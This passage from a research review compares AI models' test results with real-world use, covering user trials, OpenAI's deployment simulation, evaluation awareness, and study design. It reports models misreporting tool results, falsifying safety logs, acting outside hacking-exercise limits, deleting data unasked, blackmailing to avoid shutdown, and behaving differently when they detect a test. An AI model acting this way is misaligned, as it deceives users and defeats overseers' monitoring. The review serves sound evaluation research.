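This effect depends on how predictable a model's mistakes are, which could differ between families with the same average score. Vafa and colleagues used benchmark questions and people's stated expectations, so their data don't show how often it arises when people delegate real work.

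### Experienced programmers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on open-source projects. They had contributed to these projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

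Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had made them 20% faster. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The models were unreliable (the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions) and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. A beginner on a small new project might well have seen the opposite result.

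Early tests suggested that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone could often write the core of a solution on some of the same projects. It tended to leave out documentation and tests or to break style rules, which METR's maintainers would also object to. Tasks in the trial took about two hours on average, so a programmer had to supply much of what the model missed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, using newer tools that included agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new programmers 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

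METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

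Most of these problems would make AI look less useful than it was. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall saving of 6% and shows that the saving could be about 20% if the missing tasks and programmers resembled those who benefited most. Its assumptions were chosen to favour a large effect, so the 20% figure illustrates how much selection could hide rather than estimating the actual saving.

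The two trials suggest that AI became more useful to experienced programmers during 2025, but they can't show how much of the change came from better models, because the tools, the programmers' experience and the pay also changed. METR is considering shorter trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each programmer to use AI either always or never. Researchers could also avoid the selection problem by studying events that programmers can't control, such as the export order that cut off access to Claude Fable 5.

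### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers and governments use written biology tests to judge whether a model could help an untrained person do dangerous work. By 2025, leading models were beating experts on several of these tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help novices in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the team had picked for their high scores on written biology tests.

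Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759), but the trial was too small to conclude much about the core tasks as a whole. Hong and colleagues had expected 40.4% of people with models and 18.8% of those without to finish. Because so few did, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

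Other results point to a modest benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In cell culture, the task with the most successes, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, a model made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

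The benefit is much clearer on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four benchmarks, the novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

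The two ratios aren't strictly comparable. In cell culture, for example, no model could have raised the success rate more than 1.8-fold, because over half the control group succeeded. Still, the contrast suggests that written tests overstate how much models helped novices with practical work, and that having a person use the model explains only part of this. Some skills are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models also made mistakes that a novice couldn't recognise, often proposing the wrong materials for one of the tasks. The trial can't show whether one family helped more than another, because participants could switch between three developers' models.

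### Few models, and old ones

Most of these trials tested one to three models, or let people choose among several. The medical trial had one model from each of three families, so a difference between the models could have come from family, size or age. Merali's thirteen models allow a better estimate of the general trend, but the second experiment has only about 24 responses per model, which is too few to compare developers.

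Newer models also come out before trial results are published. The medical trial finished collecting data in October 2024 and was published in a journal in February 2026. The first METR trial ended in June 2025, and by August METR was starting another because the tools had changed. An old trial can still show that users lose information or fail to recognise a good answer, but its estimate of the level gap may not apply to current models.

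Larger trials can be affordable when members of the public can do the tasks. The medical trial paid each participant £2.25 for up to two scenarios. At that rate, testing twelve models with 600 conversations each would require about 3,600 people and £8,100 in payments. Professionals cost far more. At $150 an hour, pay for the 246 tasks in METR's first trial came to roughly $74,000. That trial compared work with and without AI, so it can't show which model family to choose.

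## Behaviour in tests compared with behaviour in deployment

The trials with users measured whether people completed a task. Developers and regulators also want to know how often a model misbehaves, for example by inventing the result of a search or helping someone plan a crime. The usual safety tests don't give that rate, because they consist of prompts chosen for their difficulty. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate, GPT-5.1 failed 15.9% of the time. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, according to Williams and colleagues, it produced hateful content in 38 of every 100,000 replies, so the test rate was about 400 times the rate in use. Developers don't expect the two rates to match, but they want a test to show at least whether the next model will behave better or worse in use.

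### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to predict the real rates directly. They call their method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
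3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a list of behaviours and the grading instructions for each, and have a language model grade the replies. The share it flags is the predicted rate.
5. After release, grade replies from real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked the current model to look up train times. The developer deletes that model's answer and has the new model write one, and the grader checks whether the new model falsely claims to have searched. The method covers only one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

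GPT-5 was the grader both before and after release. If it misses half of all cases of misbehaviour, the predicted rate and the rate measured after release both fall by half, and their ratio stays the same. A good match therefore means that the simulation predicts how often the grader will flag misbehaviour, which may differ from how often misbehaviour occurs.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. It excluded business customers, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The four releases allowed three sets of predictions because GPT-5 had no predecessor in the series.

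The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions for 20 behaviours on 6 March 2026, before the release. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, and most of the others concerned honesty. The team then improved the simulation and registered its final predictions on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

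### How close the predictions came

OpenAI reports that the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, on calculator hacking, was wrong by a factor of 21.

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about which problems will get worse. OpenAI usually judges this with a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Among 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts. All 13 concern disallowed content, such as extremism or help with violent crime, because the difficult prompts don't cover honesty. With the other behaviours included, the simulation was right in 84% of cases.

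The simulation's advantage over difficult prompts is less clear than it looks from the percentages. Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0%, so the prompts couldn't show a change in either direction. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9.

A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, though it can see which ones the simulation predicts will. For disallowed content, the simulation predicted about a dozen changes by a factor of at least 1.5, and the predicted direction was right for all but two.

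### Reusing the previous model's rates

The simplest prediction is that a new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this prediction, but the results didn't support it. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, though its predictions were slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

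| Behaviour | Predicted by simulation | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning contradicts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by more than half, when it actually rose by a fifth. The simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It is therefore mainly useful for warning of large changes, since the old rate is already a good estimate when little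 has changed.

Williams and colleagues also converted the difficult prompts into predicted rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. The simulation did better than these predictions in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because a line fitted to three points is easy to beat. The researchers also corrected an error in the fitted predictions after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation.

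To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' requests were the same in the replays as in the originals, so any remaining difference came from the simulation. That difference explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the cause was a mismatch between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, which it has since fixed.

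The search for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the researchers. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs other tests for rare but catastrophic failures.

All these predictions concern successive models from one developer, with similar users and training. They show that a simulation can predict rates within a family under those conditions, but not whether it would do as well for another developer's models.

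### How often models recognise a test

Replayed conversations also look more like real use than ordinary tests do, so they should cause less evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is in a test). A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. In one, they showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In another, they had a language model search GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

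Third, they looked for "metagaming". In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) define this as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as described. A model can do this without believing it is being tested. In one example, a model decided to obey an instruction not to use code because somebody might inspect the conversation and catch it disobeying.

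The table gives the rates that Williams and colleagues found. The scheming tests give a model opportunities to deceive people or secretly work against them.

| Source of transcripts | Identified as a test when asked (%) | Reasoning mentions an alignment test (%) | Metagaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
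| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-bench | 100.00 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

By all three measures, simulated deployment was close to real use and far from alignment tests. The model mostly identified tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

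A model can identify a test when asked without thinking about the test while taking it. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every AIME transcript when asked, but it seldom reasoned about grading while solving the problems. It reasoned about grading most of the time in the tests of scheming and cheating, whose results evaluation awareness is most likely to distort.

A model can also recognise a test without writing this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a scenario in which a model can falsify safety logs. Between a late stage of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers don't yet know whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

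Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra simulated hacking exercises. When the rules didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Its reasoning often suggested that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, the test overstates the danger. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

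### Simulating the work of coding agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because what they do next depends on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model write the tools' responses, with access to the original run and a copy of the code from that time. A judge then saw a real and a simulated run and had to pick out the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

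OpenAI used this approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The simulation was somewhat less convincing this time; the judge mistook it for the real run in 42.6% of cases. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. A mix of models produced the original work, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the close match found for GPT-5.2 in chat may not hold for newer models working as agents.

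The simulation showed less progress than a test designed to tempt the models. In that test, each model faced an extremely difficult hacking problem with an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In the simulation, serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, fell by about half, from 73 flagged tasks to 34. The test result may be correct for the behaviour it measures, but it would be a poor guide to how much misbehaviour remains in ordinary work, because the two measures cover different behaviours.

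The evaluation awareness that appeared in the models' reasoning doesn't explain Astra's improvement in the simulation. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness much more often in its own tests of Astra, in 41% to 51% of samples depending on reasoning effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

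### Public conversations as a substitute

Only a developer can replay its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. Five OpenAI models (o3 and the four GPT-5 models) each wrote a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5 grade the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the resulting rates with those in real use.

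The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The rates covered four orders of magnitude, so the predictions could still separate common problems from rare ones. They were too imprecise to predict most changes between models, because the median change from one release to the next was only a factor of 1.5 in the figures Williams and colleagues published for disallowed content.

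WildChat rates can help show which OpenAI model behaves better even when the rates themselves are inaccurate, but they often put models in the wrong order. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their WildChat rates and by their real rates. The two rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.57 across 18 categories (p = 0.00002). In a similar check, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

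Predictions were worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The 37-fold figure can't use the same measure as the threefold figure, because the mean multiplicative error over all eight misalignment categories was only 3.6. It may instead compare differences in raw rates, which tend to be larger for common behaviours, and most of the six are common.

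There is good reason to expect a difference, whatever its exact size, because about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled the long, tool-based tasks that people now give to agents.

Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which can contain evidence that a false statement was deliberate. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without the reasoning, the mean error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

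### Fifteen models from four developers

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four developers, including OpenAI, by having each model answer 10,000 WildChat prompts. Developers disagree about what content to allow, so this time GPT-5.4 flagged any reply containing something it judged misaligned, rather than checking against a fixed list of misbehaviours. A model's score was the share of its replies that were flagged.

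They compared the resulting order with results from Petri, an auditing tool developed by Anthropic. In such an audit, as Leike (2026) describes in *Alignment is not solved*, one model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the target model misbehave. Another model then judges the conversation. Eleven models appeared in both comparisons, and the Spearman correlation between the two orders was 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both.

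The two tests agree strikingly well across model families, but Sheahan and Carroll had no deployment rates for the other developers' models, so they couldn't check either ranking against real use. They had checked WildChat only for OpenAI's models, and its conversations were also originally held with OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat may therefore predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others.

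Some of the agreement may reflect release dates. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025. As with capability benchmarks, two tests are more likely to agree when the models include both old and new ones, so comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative about families. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates, so they may have misidentified a few models.

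The judge could also be biased. It wasn't told which model had written each reply, but it came from OpenAI and may favour replies that fit OpenAI's idea of a good one, a risk Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. When they replaced it with o3, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed places. This shows that the order doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The match with Petri is better evidence against a large bias, because Petri comes from a rival developer with no obvious reason to favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the WildChat grading with judges from other developers would be a more direct check.

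The agreement between the two tests is surprising because they measure such different things. Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, such as a model undermining human oversight. Most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary, and 3% of the sample contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. A model's behaviour in ordinary conversations may indicate how it would behave when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking would reveal much about the rare, serious failures.

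Leike's account gives some support to the second explanation. Anthropic created training data aimed at "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown. This behaviour fell to almost zero in Anthropic's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. If developers can remove one serious behaviour with targeted training, a model's everyday conduct may be a poor guide to whether it has that behaviour. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's results for each serious behaviour separately would help to decide between the explanations.

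WildChat's ranking agreed far more closely with another test (0.973) than with the real behaviour of OpenAI's own models (0.57). Only the lower figure involves real use, although part of the difference comes from the comparisons themselves. The five OpenAI models were more alike than the eleven models from several developers used in the other comparison, and the 0.57 averages results for individual behaviours rather than correlating overall scores.

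## The data a comparison across model families needs

Sheahan and Carroll had real rates of misbehaviour only for OpenAI's models, Zhu had benchmark scores but no real tasks, and METR had expert judgements of repairs made mostly by one developer's models. To show whether the gap differs between families, a study would have to combine what these three had separately.

### One table for tests and real work

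A comparison across model families needs a table with one row for each attempt by a configuration at a task. Some tasks would come from benchmarks and the rest from a sample of real work, and every configuration would attempt all of them. If a model ran at high reasoning effort on the benchmarks and at its default effort on the real tasks, nobody could tell whether a difference in its results came from the effort or the tasks.

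Researchers would need to run the benchmarks themselves, because developers keep changing how they produce their published scores. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 answers when testing o1 on the AIME but only 8 when testing o3. Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 runs on GPQA.

The table should keep each model's result and full response for every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that evaluators produce this information in every benchmark run but usually discard it. An average can't show which questions were faulty. With the individual results, an analyst who learns, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, that a sixth of the tasks were broken can remove them and recalculate every model's score.

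Professionals should attempt the same tasks, and graders should judge the work without knowing who or what produced it. Reviewers in METR's study were inconsistent, and without results for human work, the models would have looked worse than they were. The time people take also gives a common scale of difficulty, so an analyst can compare tasks of similar length. If the benchmark tasks take a person ten minutes and the real ones take two hours, models will probably do worse on the real ones for that reason alone.

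### How many models, from how many families

The uncertainty of a correlation depends on the number of models. To find a 95% interval for a correlation r across n models, one first converts it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both results back. A correlation of 0.67 on ten models, like the average that Wan and colleagues found between their tests and GDPval, has an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.91. The benchmark could be almost useless or excellent. With fifty independent models the interval would be 0.48 to 0.80. (These figures are for Pearson correlations, and the intervals for Spearman's are slightly wider.)

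Models from the same family aren't independent. A common correction, which Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, applies to model families, is Leslie Kish's effective sample size:

effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of models in each family and ρ is the correlation between models of the same family. If ρ is 0.6, 24 models in six families of four carry about as much information as nine independent models (24/2.8 ≈ 8.6). The table shows how much this widens the interval around a correlation of 0.67.

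| Families | Models per family | Effective number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 0.37 to 0.85 |
| 12 | 2 | 15 | 0.24 to 0.88 |
| 6 | 4 | 8.6 | −0.02 to 0.93 |
| 8 | Unlimited | 13.3 | 0.20 to 0.89 |

The last row shows a limit that more spending can't remove. As a study adds models from the same families, the effective number of models approaches the number of families divided by ρ. Cognition's comparison of leading coding models in October 2026 included eight developers. If only eight families are good enough to interest a buyer, testing more versions from each won't make the interval much narrower than the one in that row.

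The value of 0.6 is an assumption, but measurements of related quantities are similar. Bugaud tested 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images. The average question-by-question correlation in accuracy was 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families. By one measure, the 17 models were less diverse than three independent ones. Language models also share errors across families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

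These figures don't translate directly into a value for ρ. Some questions are hard for models from every family, which raises the correlations, but this shared difficulty cancels out in comparisons between models. The comparison depends on whether models of one family depart from the usual relation between benchmark and real-task scores in the same direction, which the study would have to estimate from its own results.

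A comparison across model families would also need a rule for what counts as a family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer. Among 349 models, sharing a base architecture was associated with about as much extra agreement as coming from the same company. A start-up's model built on Llama should therefore probably count as a Llama model. The paper also found that more accurate models agree more in their errors, so the leading models may be less independent of each other than a broad sample suggests.

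Kish's formula is only a rough guide. It applies to averages rather than correlations, and it assumes equally large families with the same ρ. The proper method is to resample whole families:

1. Draw families at random from those in the study until there are as many as before. The same family can come up more than once.
2. Take all the models of each family drawn, counting them twice if the family came up twice.
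3. Recalculate the correlation.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The choice of what to resample can affect the width of the intervals around models' scores. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares 703 pairs of models, but it resamples the models rather than the pairs because the pairs come from only 38 models. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, compares proposals in 200 groups of six pairs each. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs made the intervals for the four models' scores 11% to 27% wider but never changed the ranking.

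With few families even this method is shaky. Six families allow only 462 different draws, and one unusual family can dominate many of them.

A narrower question needs fewer families. A buyer choosing between two suppliers needs to know whether one supplier's models lose more on real work than the other's, not a rule that holds for all developers. Suppose each family has four models, each model attempts 500 benchmark questions and 200 real tasks, and true level gaps within a family have a standard deviation of five points. If the families didn't differ, their measured average gaps would still be up to about nine points apart in 95% of such studies. The fictional families A and B from the earlier example, whose gaps are 16.5 points apart, would be easy to tell apart. The result would apply to those two families and would be weak evidence about a third.

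### How many tasks and runs

With too few real tasks, noise hides differences between models. Suppose the six fictional models' real-task success rates were exactly right, and a buyer measured them again with a fresh sample of tasks for each model. The reliability of the results would be about 0.60 with 50 tasks per model and about 0.86 with 200. Giving every model the same tasks would improve reliability further, because an unusually easy batch would then raise all their scores.

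An evaluator with a fixed number of attempts can spend them on new tasks or on repeated runs of the same ones. For T tasks with K runs each,

variance of the measured success rate = (variance between tasks / T) + (variance between runs / TK)

Adding tasks reduces the error from both task differences and run-to-run noise, while adding runs per task reduces only the noise. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time, and two thirds of the variance comes from differences between tasks. With one attempt at each of 600 tasks, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points. With three attempts at each of 200 tasks, it is 3.1 points. Some repetition is still needed to estimate the noise, but three runs on a random subset of the tasks would be enough.

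Measuring rare misbehaviour requires far larger samples. If a behaviour occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing no case in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces this result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper on medical trials. An evaluator who sees no case in 100,000 conversations therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.003%. A service with ten million conversations a day could have 300 cases a day at that rate.

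Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result suggests that a behaviour is only half as common as feared. If the feared rate is 1%, a clean result on 138 prompts halves the odds of that rate relative to a rate of 0.5%. If the feared rate is one in 100,000, halving the odds in the same way takes about 139,000 conversations.

Comparing two families is even harder. Suppose a model from one family misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and a model from another in 20. A study would need about 245,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. OpenAI used samples of comparable size for most of its own models, but an outside group could not have people grade nearly that many conversations. For the rarest behaviours, a targeted test may be the only practical option. Kaur gives the example of a test that provokes the behaviour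 in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One such test would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts for a behaviour with a feared rate of 0.1%.

### Choosing the real tasks

A random sample requires a list to draw from. For work in the United States, the obvious list is O*NET, a Department of Labor database that divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks and groups similar tasks into 2,087 work activities. For example, one of a software developer's 17 tasks is to modify existing software to fix errors or improve performance.

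Existing collections cover only parts of this list. Wan and colleagues searched 4.5 million public conversations for requests that matched O*NET activities, and counted an activity as covered if they found at least 50 matching requests. They compared the result with Anthropic's usage data and GDPval, but the three sources use different units.

| Source | Unit | Share of US list covered |
|---|---|---|
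| Public conversations | Work activities | 6.9% (143 of 2,087) |
| Claude usage data, January 2026 | Tasks | 17.2% |
| Claude usage data, January 2026 | Work activities | About half |
| GDPval | Occupations | 4.3% (44 of 1,016) |

Claude's usage data covers 17.2% of tasks but about half of activities, since an activity counts as covered if any one of its tasks is. The 17.2% is therefore not comparable with the 6.9% of activities covered by the public conversations, and the two figures don't show that Claude users do about two and a half times as many kinds of work as the people in those conversations. The 6.9% also reflects a limited budget. Wan and colleagues estimate that a full search would have covered up to 38.6% of activities, at about 300 times the cost.

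Even the full search would have missed most activities, so Wan and colleagues used a model to generate requests for the activities that had no real ones. To check the generated requests, they compared them with real requests for 20 activities. The rankings of ten models on the two kinds of request had an average correlation of 0.67, the same as the correlation with GDPval. Generated requests are a reasonable stopgap, but this correlation is too weak for them to replace real ones in a study of how models handle real work.

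A better approach is to draw activities from O*NET at random, then ask people in the relevant jobs for their most recent piece of that work, with all the files and messages that came with it. Asking for the most recent one keeps people from picking a tidy example. The chance of drawing an activity should be proportional to the hours people spend on it, or the sample will give rare duties the same weight as daily ones. Current benchmarks are weighted very differently. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematics, coding and similar topics receive 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs.

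Some of the activities drawn will be physical, and the study should report how many it excluded for that reason. O*NET also leaves out activities that aren't part of a job. In a sample of a million conversations from Claude's consumer service in November 2025, Anthropic classified 46% as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal. A study of how well models serve the public would need a second list of activities, which could come from conversations that users had agreed to share.

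### The tasks people don't bring

Taking success rates from records of use would be much cheaper, and Anthropic has published some. Claude judged whether it had completed the task in each conversation, which gave success rates of 67% in the consumer service and 49% among customers who connect their own software to the model. For those customers, success fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In the consumer service, a straight line through the data reaches 50% at about 19 hours. On METR's benchmark, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model in use at the time, fell to 50% at about two hours.

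As Anthropic notes, METR assigns a fixed set of tasks to every model, while users choose what to bring and may avoid tasks they expect to fail. Users in a chat can also break a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Because of these differences, we can't conclude that Claude does better in real use than on tests. A better model also wouldn't necessarily have a higher success rate, because its users might respond by giving it harder work.

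Selection can also make equally capable families appear to differ. Suppose two models can each do half of all tasks. The first has experienced users, who bring it 80% of the tasks it can do and 20% of those it can't, so it succeeds on 80% of what it receives. The second has new users who can't yet tell which tasks it can do, so they bring it both kinds equally often and it succeeds on 50%. The recorded success rates differ by 30 points.

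Selection worked in the opposite direction in METR's second trial because programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Both problems arise because people know that a model may do the task when they decide whether to submit it. A study can avoid this by sampling from everything people did in a week and giving the same tasks to every model. It should also ask the workers which tasks they would have handed to a model. Success on those tasks is a better guide to current use than success on all tasks, which better indicates what would happen if an employer automated the whole job.

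### What the tasks and the grading would cost

Wan and colleagues estimate that their invented requests for 43 occupations cost less than $1,000 to produce, and that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000. The second figure is a rough calculation:

30 tasks × 5 reviews × 109 minutes × the average wage, summed over 44 occupations ≈ $566,000

Wan and colleagues estimate that a GDPval task cost about $430, against less than 50 cents for an invented request, but they have low to medium confidence in the GDPval figure. For review time they used 109 minutes, the average an expert took to review a model's output, because GDPval's makers didn't report how long it took to review the tasks themselves. They also left out the time spent writing the tasks, so the true cost was probably higher. They acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better, since a task might ask for a whole legal brief where an invented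 request asks only for some of the research.

The comparison covers only making the tasks, and experts also have to grade the results. If 24 configurations each attempt 200 tasks once, there are 4,800 pieces of work to grade. Having an expert grade each piece once would cost about $410,000, at 109 minutes per piece and the estimate's implied average wage of about $47 an hour. Running the models is likely to be much cheaper. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, made 21,730 runs on nine agent benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run, though long tasks with an expensive model can cost far more.

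Experts could grade a random fifth of the work for about $82,000, while a language model grades all of it. Comparing the two sets of grades on that fifth would show how to correct the model's grades. Each model family needs its own correction, because a grader that favours its own developer's style would otherwise create the kind of difference between families that the study is meant to measure.

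### Scaffolds and providers

Changing the scaffold can affect one model's score more than another's. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that it moved the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15 points, and GPT-5's by up to 11. Epoch found a smaller spread when it varied prompts and temperature on GPQA Diamond, but that spread could be due to chance because the benchmark has only 198 questions.

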